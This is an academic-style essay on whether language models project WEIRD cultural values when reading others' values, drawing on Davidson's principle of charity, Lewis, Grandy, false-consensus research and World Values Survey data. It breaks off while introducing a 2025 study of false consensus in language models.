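# Cultural Skew in Language Models' Readings of Human Values, and the Charge of Projection

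## Interpreting other people's values and the charge of projection

Interpreting someone's values means working out what they care about from what they say and do. A doctor does this when a patient refuses treatment, and a pollster does it when reading survey answers. Interpreters have values too, and they project when they read other people's values as closer to their own than they are. Some philosophers hold that we can understand another person only by assuming that we largely share their beliefs and values. Critics reply that interpreters who assume this attribute their own morality to everyone else. This decades-old dispute now extends to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They interpret people's values on a very large scale, and their own answers to moral questions resemble those of some populations much more than others.

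Suppose a woman turns down a better job in another country and goes on living with her parents. Perhaps she values duty to her family and acted on it. Or perhaps she values her career and wanted the job, but gave in to pressure at home. Both readings fit the facts so far.

More facts would help, but less than one might hope. If she says she is glad she stayed, one interpreter will think she is sincere and another will think she is making peace with a loss. If she cries after turning the job down, that also fits the duty reading, since people grieve over what they give up for duty. An interpreter who thinks grown children owe their parents care will find the duty reading natural and will need a special reason to give it up. Someone who thinks adults should live their own lives will start from the opposite reading. The two can disagree even if both are careful and wish her well.

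Starting points like these differ a great deal between countries. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in representative national samples, includes the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". Respondents pick one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. In the Chinese data from 2018, catalogued in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 62% agreed strongly and another 36.2% agreed. In IHSN's entry for Germany, from 2017–18, only 10.5% agreed strongly and 37.2% agreed, while 36.2% disagreed or disagreed strongly. These percentages come from raw interview counts and aren't estimates for the whole population, but the gap is very wide. It doesn't show how any particular Chinese or German interpreter would read the woman, but it suggests that many of them would have different starting points.

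### The principle of charity and the charge against it

The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should read others as mostly consistent and mostly right, as judged by the interpreter's own views. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Donald Davidson, asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language from only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. He called this radical interpretation.

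Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, explains why charity looks unavoidable when interpreting an unfamiliar language. An interpreter who hears a certain word whenever a rabbit runs past, and takes it to mean "rabbit", already assumes that the speaker has seen the rabbit too and is speaking truly about it. Likewise, the interpreter can translate a word as "and" only if the speaker reasons sensibly with it. Without a large stock of shared beliefs, the interpreter couldn't identify the sentences on which the two of them disagree, so the principle has little to do with kindness, despite its name. On this view, people can still be wrong or irrational, but only if they get most things right.

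Davidson included values in the demand. In *Mental Events*, he wrote that a good interpretation will present the speaker as someone whose attitudes are consistent, whose beliefs are true and who is "a lover of the good". The interpreter judges what is true or good by their own standards. Davidson also held that nobody can assign attitudes to a person one at a time, because each makes sense only alongside the rest. He conceded that no simple theory of a person will meet all these demands, and that several theories may strike an acceptable compromise, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. The woman who stayed at home looks like a small example of this. Each reading makes her intelligible, and if the evidence supports them equally, the interpreter can choose by their own idea of the good.

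Critics object to this, and Dresner describes their charge as one of "intellectual imperialism, or hubris". If interpreters must presuppose that foreigners largely agree with them, they seem bound to reduce every foreign outlook to their own. Applied to values, the charge is ethnocentrism. The interpreter treats one culture's morality as the human default and explains departures from it as confusion or pressure. Such projection can come from generosity as easily as from contempt. An interpreter who prizes independence and wants to think well of the woman, for example, will credit her with ambition and blame her parents. The error is hard to notice partly because the reading flatters her.

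Dresner offers several replies on Davidson's behalf. One is that the agreement charity requires is mostly about mundane things, such as whether the cat is on the table, so cultures can still differ over ethics. This helps less than it seems to in the woman's case, because two interpreters can agree with her about every fact of the job and the household and still disagree about what she values. Another reply is that charity only requires interpreters to attribute to her an outlook like the one they would have had in her position. This comes close to the rival principle of humanity and gives more weight to her circumstances. But interpreters still have to imagine being her, and may bring many of their own assumptions when they do.

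### What human interpreters can and cannot show

Experimental evidence suggests that people's moral views affect what they think others value. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder that used two stories about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels a pull toward equality and acts on that. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. Readers tended to say that Jim did not value discrimination in the first story but did value equality in the second. Jim's psychology has the same structure in both stories, so the readers' own view of equality seems to explain their different answers.

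Newman and colleagues argue that people imagine everyone has a "true self" deep down that leans toward whatever the observer thinks is good. An earlier, related experiment described a man whose considered belief about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Liberal participants tended to see the belief as part of his true self when it was accepting, and conservatives when it was disapproving. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated a related experiment with 803 Americans. Participants again saw a change in someone's character as truer to that person when it fitted their own politics. The effect was much larger than in the original study, at 0.35 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1.

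These results closely resemble what the charge of projection describes, but they don't establish it. Jim is a character in a short story, so nobody can look up what he really values. The experiments therefore show influence, but not the error that projection requires. Lee and Feldman also measured their participants' politics because they could not assign them. Liberals and conservatives tend to differ in religion, age and the people they know, and any of these might shape a reading. Perceived social norms are another possibility, since participants who thought a change was socially approved were somewhat more likely to see the true self in it.

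The difficulty grows when the question is about culture, because no one can raise the same person once in China and once in Germany and then ask both versions about the woman and her parents. Even measuring a person's background is awkward. People who first state their own view of family duty may then read the woman differently, and if they are asked about her first, their answer may affect the view they state.

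### A language model as the interpreter

A language model is easier to study, mainly because of how developers make it. They first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any sort of text, including text written from viewpoints that few of its sources share. Developers then post-train the model, using examples, ratings and written principles to shape how it answers. Text prediction provides most of the model's information about how people in China or Germany live, and post-training strongly influences what it says when a user asks for its opinion.

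This lets researchers do several things they can't do with people. They can ask a model for its own view in one conversation and for a reading of someone else's in another, with no memory carried over, and repeat each question as often as they like. They can also compare models that share the same text training and differ only in their later training. The method is limited because developers rarely publish everything that went into a model, its answers can shift with the wording of a question, and a finding about models does not automatically hold for people.

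*Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) put the English share of OpenAI's training text at 93% and described the models of that time as reflecting the values of the Western English-speaking world. Researchers usually call this skew WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The term comes from a 2010 review article about psychology, *The weirdest people in the world?*, in which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan objected that behavioural scientists routinely make broad claims about human beings from samples taken entirely from WEIRD societies, very often American undergraduates. Their more controversial claim, as outlined in Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), was that these subjects tend to be outliers wherever good cross-cultural data exist, on traits that include visual perception, cooperation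 and the sense of fairness. If so, a WEIRD interpreter who treats their own society as the norm is using an unusual baseline.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the samples were badly unbalanced, but suggested that some apparently deep differences arise because people in different places understand the experiment differently. They had in mind economic games, in which players divide or exchange money. The caution applies to surveys too, because any benchmark for other people's values depends on someone's interpretation of the questions and answers.

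The World Values Survey is the usual benchmark in studies of language models. National teams translate a single English questionnaire, and interviewers ask the questions mostly face to face. The survey covers family duty, politics, religion, trust and many other topics, so it can show what people in a country tend to think about quite specific matters.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is more general. It scores how much people care about moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The original version had 30 items, and much of the data behind it came from visitors to an English-language academic website. Later work found that response patterns differed between countries, which made scores hard to compare. Atari, Haidt and colleagues therefore revised it as the MFQ-2 in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. The MFQ-2 has 36 items and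 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. One authority item reads "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". Respondents rate how well it describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

People in WEIRD nations endorse purity and loyalty least, according to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, and people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco endorse them considerably more. An interpreter from a WEIRD background who projects their own values would therefore probably underestimate how much Moroccans care about purity. Researchers can check this prediction against data.

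### Own answers, readings and endorsements

A model's "cultural bias" can refer to bias in its own answers, in its readings of other people's values, or in its endorsements. If a researcher asks whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, without mentioning any person or country, the model gives its own answer. If the researcher asks what most people in China think about that duty, or what the woman who stayed at home values, the model gives a reading, which can be right or wrong about the people it describes. If the woman herself asks whether she should take the job, a reply that recommends something or approves of a choice is an endorsement.

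A model could state an individualist view of family life as its own and still describe Chinese opinion accurately, much as a good anthropologist describes customs without sharing them. It could also read the woman correctly as devoted to her parents and then advise her to leave anyway. She might reasonably resent that advice, but the model would not have misunderstood her. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found in *Which Humans?* that models' resemblance to human respondents fades with cultural distance from WEIRD societies. This is evidence that models' own answers lean WEIRD, but it does not by itself show that models misread anyone.

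A misreading does not by itself show projection, because a stereotype can produce the same error. Benkler and colleagues told an OpenAI model of the time to answer interview questions as a person of a given age, nationality and sex. They then compared its answers about fundamental beliefs with those of real World Values Survey respondents in eight countries, on a scale from traditional to secular values. In most of the countries, the model's simulated people were more traditional than the real ones, and the fit was worst for highly secular countries such as the Czech Republic and Japan. Americans are also more traditional on this scale than Czechs or Japanese, so the error could have come from a pull toward American values. It could also have come from a stereotype of Japan as a traditional country. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every prompt specified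 an age, a nationality or a sex, so there were no answers of the model's own to compare with its readings of others.

The charge of projection is that when a language model misjudges other people's values, it errs toward its own answers. Testing this requires the model's own answers, its readings of other people, and a record of what those people actually value.

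## How seeking agreement shapes the interpretation of values

Davidson's case for charity starts from a circular problem. An interpreter who knew what a speaker's words meant could learn her beliefs by listening to her, and one who knew her beliefs could work out what her words meant, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson gives the example of two friends watching a ketch sail by. One of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he has more likely identified the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently from his friend. The friend has to decide what he believes and what he means at the same time.

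Davidson's solution is to hold belief fixed and work out meaning from there. The interpreter assumes, as charity requires, that the speaker is mostly right, and translates each sentence the speaker accepts with one that the interpreter thinks is true in the same circumstances. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) describes how Davidson later divided charity into two parts: coherence, which requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely consistent and rational, and correspondence, which requires finding her beliefs largely true. The two can conflict, because sometimes the only way to make sense of a speaker's reasoning is to attribute a false belief to her.

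### From beliefs to values

Davidson's early work on interpretation was mostly about belief and meaning. He added desire in *Expressing Evaluations*, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). There the interpreter's evidence is that the speaker would prefer one of her sentences to be true rather than another. Davidson thinks an interpreter could discover this before knowing what the sentences mean, because people's choices reveal their preferences.

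The next step uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. A sentence that is bound to be true, such as "tomorrow it will snow or it won't", gets a value of zero, because nobody would pay to make it true. For any other sentence S, the value of its being true and the value of its being false must average out to zero once each is weighted by its probability:

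P(S) × V(S) + P(not-S) × V(not-S) = 0

Davidson imagines someone with two equally strong wishes for tomorrow, that no nuclear war breaks out and that a quarter turns up on the pavement. Suppose each outcome has a value of 1 for this person. They would hate a war, say at −99, but would hardly mind if no quarter turned up, say at −0.01. The equation then implies that they see a 99% chance of no war and about a 1% chance of the quarter turning up. These invented numbers show how an interpreter could recover beliefs from preferences. Davidson concludes that desire is in one way more basic than belief, since enough knowledge of a person's desires reveals their beliefs, but not the reverse.

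The method needs the interpreter to recognise negation, so Davidson shows how the interpreter could use a pattern of preferences to identify an expression meaning "not both", from which logicians can define "not", "and" and "or". After that, the interpreter can match sentences to the speaker's surroundings, as with the word for "rabbit". Davidson wants to show how beliefs, desires and meanings must fit together for understanding to be possible, and doesn't suggest that anyone actually learns a language this way. Whether a language model could take part in this, having learned mostly from text, is a separate question.

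Charity applies to values for the same reason that it applies to beliefs. Davidson holds that the content of a desire, like that of a belief, depends on what causes it. An interpreter can identify what someone wants only by finding things that affect them both and assuming that they respond in basically similar ways. So the interpreter must "match up your values with mine", though only enough "to give point to our differences". In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson describes this as a pressure toward agreement that works alongside a pressure toward consistency. If someone seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, an interpreter will suspect that she changed her mind. If she seems to want something the interpreter finds worthless, the interpreter will also look for another reading, although other evidence can override this.

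Pascal Engel, writing in Argumenta, finds that the argument does not extend easily from beliefs to desires. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that opaque objects can block light, but someone who wants an ice cream need not want a strawberry one. Desires imply fewer other desires than beliefs imply other beliefs, so the interpreter has less of a pattern to work with. Engel concludes that the argument has to be about desires that include a judgement that something is good. The case of the woman who turned down the job abroad fits this restriction, because the dispute is about what she thinks worthwhile.

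Davidson writes that in the best interpretation, the interpreter "reads his own beliefs and standards of rationality into the minds of others", and that the result is as objectively correct as any interpretation could be. Anyone who calls this distortion would need some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and Davidson thinks there isn't one. This is a good answer to the charge that all interpretation distorts, but a weaker answer to the charge that a particular reading does, because that reading can be compared with another. One of the two readings of the woman, for example, may fit better once she has said more.

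An interpreter who expects too little agreement can also go wrong, by giving up the search for common ground too early. In *The Objectivity of Values*, Davidson recalls that Darwin took the people of Patagonia for simple brutes whose language was a series of grunts. In the 1880s the missionary Thomas Bridges found that one of their languages had a complex grammar and a vocabulary that no one had suspected. The travel writer Bruce Chatwin, whom Davidson quotes, adds that many people found few words for moral ideas in such languages and assumed that the speakers had no such ideas.

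### Ten uses of one word

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson says that a good interpretation "optimizes agreement" and that this leaves room for errors the interpreter can explain, though some of his wording suggests that an interpreter should seek as much agreement as possible. Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, takes Davidson's aim to be allowing error wherever it is easiest to explain, rather than minimizing it.

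In an invented example, a community applies the word *talu* to ten kinds of act. An interpreter has narrowed its meaning to "right" or "respectful", and comes from a society that expects adults to live their own lives. The table shows how many uses of the word the interpreter would consider true under each translation.

| Acts that people call *talu* | True if it means "right" | True if it means "respectful" |
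|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost purse, keeping a promise, answering truthfully, thanking a host, apologising for an insult | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pulling a stranger's child out of a river | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Refusing a job abroad to stay with one's parents, letting one's father choose one's spouse, keeping quiet when an elder is wrong, handing one's wages to one's parents | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All ten | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

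An interpreter who maximizes agreement will translate *talu* as "respectful", which removes the disagreement. When people say that refusing the job is *talu*, the interpreter can agree that it is respectful and still think it a mistake. But if the speakers meant that refusing was right, the interpreter has mistaken a moral claim they would dispute for a remark about good manners. This resembles the yawl case, except that reinterpreting the word now conceals what people value.

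An interpreter who optimizes agreement considers whether the mismatches make sense, as well as how many there are. Translating *talu* as "respectful" produces only one mismatch, but it is hard to see why anyone would describe rescuing a drowning child as respectful. The four mismatches produced by "right" all involve deference to parents or elders, and a single kind of upbringing could explain them. An interpreter who follows Davidson's more careful wording might well choose "right" despite its lower score. More evidence would help, such as whether people feel guilty when they fail to do what is *talu*, or whether they have another word for politeness.

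Translating the word as "right" preserves the disagreement, but the interpreter can still obscure it when explaining it. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, describes how people usually make sense of an acquaintance's surprising political opinion. They first suppose that he has some facts wrong. If his facts seem fine, they suppose that he has dubious values, and only as a last resort do they decide that he is being irrational. An interpreter who treats the four family cases this way may first suppose that people in the community overestimate how much parents suffer when their children leave. If that is false, the interpreter may decide that the young are only repeating what their families want to hear. Either explanation could be correct. But if people know the facts and give their parents more weight, the interpreter has mistaken a value for a factual error or a fear.

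Kauppinen also uses charity to explain Knobe and Roedder's finding that readers are more willing to say a conflicted man values equality than to say he values discrimination. When someone's attitudes conflict, interpreters imagine a background that makes the side they approve of seem to reflect the person's real values. Charity has limits, since nobody hesitates to attribute terrible values to Hitler. It matters most for people who are divided, as the woman may be if she cried after turning the job down.

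Kauppinen regards this as a sound way to interpret people. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to kick a man who is lying on the ground and good to keep a promise, so an interpreter who assumes this will usually be right. This is a reasonable argument for seeking agreement on the first six uses of *talu*, but a much weaker one for the other four, because thoughtful people disagree about how much adults owe their parents.

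Both translations could also be wrong. Baldino accepts that nobody can understand a speaker without charity, but argues that an interpreter may lack the concepts needed to be charitable. Someone who doesn't understand cricket can't see what a knowledgeable spectator sees at a match, however hard they try to agree with the spectator. Perhaps *talu* refers to something that rescuing someone from a river and obeying a father have in common, and the interpreter's language has no word for it. Baldino proposes learning the new concepts from scratch, without translating them into old ones. Until the interpreter has done so, the score of nine out of ten shows only how closely one of their own words can match the foreign one.

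### Would well-informed people agree?

Davidson claims that people who were right about all the non-evaluative facts and fully understood one another would agree on their basic values. In *The Objectivity of Values*, he argues that two people genuinely disagree about whether an act is right only if they mean the same thing by "right". To mean the same thing, they must share criteria for using the word, and those criteria settle who is correct. If neither ignorance nor confusion explains an apparent disagreement, then it isn't genuine, and the interpreter should suspect a bad interpretation.

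An interpreter who applies this strictly to the four family cases must conclude either that the community is ignorant or confused about something, or that *talu* doesn't mean "right". Yet the same essay allows for "real differences in norms among those who understand each other", as long as they share a wider framework. The two passages are hard to reconcile. The second would let the interpreter record that the community cares more about deference to parents, which may well be true.

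In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* (2007), Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of mind for the sake of argument and concludes that it implies agreement on only a small core of basic values, such as being consistent, acting in ways that serve one's goals and taking all the evidence into account. We could not interpret a creature that ignored these entirely. Shared criteria may not settle disputes about other values, even among people who know all the non-evaluative facts.

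One reason is that the criteria often include values. People might agree that a compliment is right if it does the recipient good but disagree about what does a person good. They might also weigh the same considerations differently, each in a coherent way. And they can dispute the criteria themselves, as rational and intelligent people do in arguments about abortion or income tax. Lillehammer argues that even if people with different criteria for justice have different concepts, and so aren't really disagreeing, they would still have to decide which concept should guide them. Similarly, even if *talu* means "respectful", the community and the interpreter may still disagree about whether the woman should take the job.

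Lillehammer thinks Davidson himself places fairness, justice and social welfare far from the core, but Davidson claims less than that. In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, he considers how a seller might judge which of two buyers wants a house more, and says that issues of fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we attribute preferences to people. His point is that the seller can judge how much each buyer wants the house before deciding what would be fair. This supports Lillehammer's conclusion, although Davidson doesn't concede that well-informed people could disagree about justice forever. If interpreters don't specially rely on ideas of justice to understand people, then understanding people doesn't guarantee that those ideas will be shared.

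In 1989, the American philosopher David Lewis considered and rejected a Davidsonian account of mind and value, which implies that anything with a mind has mostly good values. Lillehammer quotes his verdict that the account is "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

Susan Hurley, in work from the same year, defended a weaker version. On her view, shared values determine what can count as a reason, but not which reasons outweigh others. An interpreter must be able to see both a career and a duty to one's parents as things a person could care about, but doesn't have to rank them as the woman does. To decide what someone ought to do all things considered, Hurley looks for the theory that makes the most coherent sense of the competing values, though as Lillehammer notes, she doesn't claim to have found it. Her view is more plausible than full convergence, but it leaves open most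 of what separates cultures. Chinese and German respondents to the World Values Survey could all recognise a parent's needs as a reason to stay at home and still differ greatly over how strong that reason is.

Another defence builds on Davidson's reply to sceptics about knowledge of the external world. He argued that nobody's beliefs can be mostly false, because a person with mostly false beliefs would be impossible to interpret. Myers asks in *Finding Value in Davidson* (2004) whether a similar argument could answer sceptics about objective values. Interpreters have to work out desires together with beliefs and meanings, and Davidson held that charity must govern desires too. If so, people could not be mostly wrong about what is good either.

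Engel's essay in Argumenta describes a requirement that Myers later set out with Claudine Verheggen. They say that rational people form their motives in line with what they believe they have reason to do. This partly answers the worry about ice cream, because a desire that depends on a judgement about reasons has to fit with a person's other judgements. It doesn't answer Lillehammer's objection. Guaranteeing that nobody is wrong about most values doesn't settle which values people share, and the woman could agree with the interpreter about nearly everything except what she owes her parents.

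### The principle of humanity and Lewis's version of charity

Richard Grandy introduced the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) because charity sometimes makes people right by accident. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. It makes far more sense to think that the glass misled Paul, as it would almost anyone, than to take his remark to be about the man in the garden. An interpreter who only wanted the remark to be true would choose the second reading. Grandy's rule is that interpreters should take the connections between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings to be as similar to their own as possible, even if the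 beliefs and desires themselves differ.

The principle of humanity lets the interpreter translate *talu* as "right" and expect people to approve of the four acts if they grew up in families where the old depend on their children, without assuming that anyone is ignorant or confused. It therefore avoids the simplest kind of projection, which assumes that other people's values must resemble the interpreter's own.

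Whether it avoids projection altogether depends on what the interpreter counts as the woman's circumstances. If these include only the job offer and the household, the interpreter will imagine someone much like themselves living in her house, and will probably conclude that she wanted to leave. If they also include her upbringing, the interpreter needs to know how such an upbringing affects people, and may rely on what they have heard about her country. They might then assume she holds the typical opinion there, even if she has always rejected it. Davidson distrusted this kind of imagining. He saw only two possible answers to the question of what I would prefer if I were you, either what I prefer now or what you prefer now. That seems hasty, since people can make reasonable guesses about how a different childhood would have changed them. But an interpreter who knows little about the woman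 will have mainly their own life or a stereotype to base the guess on.

Lewis proposed his own version of charity in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Under this principle, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, given the life he has led. The interpreter should treat Karl as learning from evidence in the same way the interpreter does, so that their beliefs differ only because their experiences do. The interpreter should also treat Karl as sharing the same basic values, meaning things worth wanting for their own sake, so that their desires differ only because their beliefs do. Lewis could hold this and later reject the stronger argument about mind and value, because assigning shared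 values to Karl doesn't show that those values are correct.

Lewis's rule comes very close to the principle of humanity in how it treats beliefs. It allows people to value different things, but traces those differences back to their beliefs. Suppose the interpreter's basic value is that people's lives should go well, and the woman thinks lives go best when families stay together. The interpreter can then accept her devotion to her parents as sincere. But suppose she thinks she owes them care even if nobody's life, including theirs, goes better for it. Lewis's rule will then push the interpreter to find some further purpose behind her duty, unless the interpreter also values such duties for their own sake. So his version can be charged with projection only when people's values don't depend on their beliefs about the world.

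Lewis admits that the standard is only the interpreter's opinion and asks whose opinion anyone would rather use. For the woman's values, the natural answer is her own, but the interpreter is trying to find out what her opinion is.

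## How projection can be told apart from ignorance and stereotype

An interpreter who fills gaps in the evidence with their own opinion will tend to misjudge people in a predictable direction. Suppose an interpreter has to guess how strongly the people of a country agree, on average, that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. The scale runs from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Let T be the country's true average, O the interpreter's own answer and P the reading. Under projection,

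P = wO + (1 − w)T

Here w is the weight the interpreter gives to their own answer. If w is 0, the reading is correct, and if w is 1, the interpreter attributes their own view to everyone.

Ignorance and stereotype also produce wrong readings, but those errors don't depend on the interpreter's own view. An interpreter who knows little about a country may guess something close to the world average. One who relies on a stereotype exaggerates how far the country differs from that average. The table uses invented figures for three countries and an interpreter whose own answer is 2.0. Under projection, the interpreter gives that answer half the weight. Under ignorance, each reading is halfway between the truth and the world average of 3.4. Under stereotype, the interpreter overstates each country's distance from the world average by half.

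| | Truth | Projection | Ignorance | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Country B | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Country C | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

All three sets of readings correlate perfectly with the true values. Correlation measures only whether the readings and the true values rise and fall together, so stretching, squeezing or shifting every reading by the same rule doesn't change it. If a model's readings correlate highly with a survey, they reflect roughly how countries compare, but the model may still be projecting.

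An error for a single country can also be mistaken for projection. For country A, the ignorant interpreter guesses 3.8 instead of 4.2. This error is in the direction of the interpreter's own answer of 2.0, although that answer did not influence the guess. For country C, the stereotype also shifts the reading in the direction of 2.0, from 2.4 to 1.9.

The three countries together are more informative. The stereotype widens the gap between A and C from 1.8 to 2.7, while projection and ignorance both halve it to 0.9. Unlike ignorance, projection also shifts the average reading, lowering it by 0.7. The interpreter's own answer is 1.4 below the world average, so dividing 0.7 by 1.4 recovers the weight of 0.5. This works even if the interpreter is also somewhat ignorant or prone to stereotypes, because those errors cancel out across the three countries.

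The calculation fails if the interpreter's own answer equals the world average, because projection and ignorance then predict the same readings. Researchers therefore need questions on which the interpreter holds an unusual view, or an interpreter whose view they can change. If this interpreter's answer rose from 2.0 to 4.0, projection would raise the three readings to 4.1, 3.8 and 3.2, while ignorance and stereotype would leave them unchanged.

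Changing the interpreter's view also helps in a harder case, where the interpreter is wrong about the world average. Someone who has read mostly American books might assume that people everywhere are roughly like Americans, and rely on that assumption whenever they know little about a country. If their own views are also American, their errors will look exactly like projection. A language model could easily be in this position, because the same English text may shape both its answers and its picture of a typical person.

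### The false consensus effect

Psychologists have studied a bias closely related to projection since the 1970s. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a supermarket has filmed the reader praising it and asks them to sign a release so it can use the film in an advertisement. Students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. In all four stories, students who would make a given choice thought it was more common than students who wouldn't, by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

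Another of their experiments used a real request. The experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed estimated that 62.2% of others would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0%.

People can still recognize that they are in the minority. Ross and colleagues point out that someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but will still find it less strange than the rest of us do. They also found that people tend to draw stronger conclusions about the character of someone who chooses differently than they would, although this was clear in only two of the four stories. An interpreter who would have taken the job abroad may therefore think that the woman's refusal reveals a lot about her, while one who would have stayed may see it as an ordinary response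 to the situation.

At least one of the two groups must be wrong, since they give different estimates of the same percentage, but the gap doesn't prove that people err toward their own answers. In a story about whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, 80% of the students chose to write alone. Those students underestimated how many of their peers agreed with them, putting the figure at only 67.4%.

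The false consensus effect is well established. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 analysis that combined 115 tests and found a moderate effect. Professional knowledge of public opinion doesn't seem to remove it. In a 2024 study the paper cites, lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites judged public opinion to be closer to their own views than it was.

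### When one's own answer is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that much of this effect is sensible reasoning. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) compares it to drawing chips from a bag. If two people don't know the mix of blue and red chips, and one draws a blue chip and the other a red one, the first should expect more blue chips than the second does. A student's own choice is like one chip from a bag of Stanford students. It would be odd for the student to treat another student's choice as evidence about the group but not their own.

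The difference can be large. If every mix of colours is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of chips drawn and k is how many of them were blue. After one draw, the person with the blue chip should estimate 67% and the person with the red chip 33%. A gap of 33 points is therefore reasonable for people who know nothing else, and the gaps among the Stanford students were smaller than that.

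Dawes also reports evidence that using one's own answer helps. Students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items on a personality questionnaire. They were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they guessed that the majority disagreed.

But Stanford students do know other things about Stanford students, and the more an interpreter knows about a group, the less their own answer should count. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested this by describing the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asking them to imagine meeting one, then three, and finally twenty of the original participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. By the twentieth, a student's own choice should change their best estimate of the percentage who agreed by less than five points. Yet students who would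 have worn the sign themselves still gave estimates about 15 points higher than those who would have refused.

Krueger and Clement also devised a way to separate this bias from reasonable inference, by checking across many questions whether a person's errors lean toward their own answers. In their example, 70% of filmgoers like actors A and B, and 30% like C and D. Someone who likes everyone except D might estimate 80% for each of the first three and 20% for D, or 60% for each of the first three and 40% for D. Both sets correlate equally well with the truth, at 0.58. But the errors in the more extreme estimates correlate with the person's own likes at 0.66, and those in the cautious estimates at −0.17. An interpreter who gave their own answer the right weight would still make mistakes, but over many questions those mistakes wouldn't favour their own side.

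When 122 students judged 40 personality statements, the correlation between their errors and their own answers averaged 0.16. This bias is small, but neither warning the students about it nor showing them the correct figure after each estimate reduced it. They would have had almost no accuracy if they had ignored their own answers, so projection helped them even though they overdid it. Dawes accepts that giving too much weight to oneself is a real bias, but he objects to treating every gap between the two groups as evidence of it.

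Dawes's argument gives less support to an interpreter outside the group. When a German interpreter guesses what people in China think, the interpreter's own answer is a sample from a different population, so it is useful only if the two populations give similar answers. They probably do on questions such as whether it is good to keep a promise, which is why charity works well there. They seem to differ a good deal on care for ageing parents. An outsider's answer can even be misleading, as in a study Dawes describes where business students predicted how consumers would answer a survey and the students' own answers ran opposite to the consumers'. An interpreter can estimate how similar two groups are by comparing them on questions where the answers are known, but can't assume that the similarity extends to a new question.

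People seem to rely on themselves less when judging outsiders. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *‘They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me’*, cite an analysis of 48 studies in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.46 with their descriptions of groups they belonged to, but only at 0.13 with their descriptions of other groups. These figures measure perceived similarity, some of which may be real, but they suggest that the charge of projection applies more to how people read their own group than to how they read foreigners. In two experiments, however, Riketta and Sacramento found that participants saw another group as more like themselves when they believed the two groups were cooperating rather than competing. Goodwill toward foreigners may therefore make projection more likely, as critics of charity fear.

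Dawes's argument offers little defence for a language model whose readings of other people's values move with its own answers, and less than it offers a person. The model's answers aren't random draws from any population, since developers have partly chosen them through post-training. The model has also learned from a great deal of text about most countries, so its own answer should add little to the evidence it already has.

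### False consensus in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four Stanford stories to four language models available in early 2024. Each model answered as 40 students, half Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. When the models could choose freely, they nearly always picked the same option. GPT-4, for example, chose to write the term paper alone for all 40 students. Because the test needs students who chose each option, the researchers inserted a choice into the conversation as if the model had made it. They then asked the model what percentage of the student's peers would choose each option.

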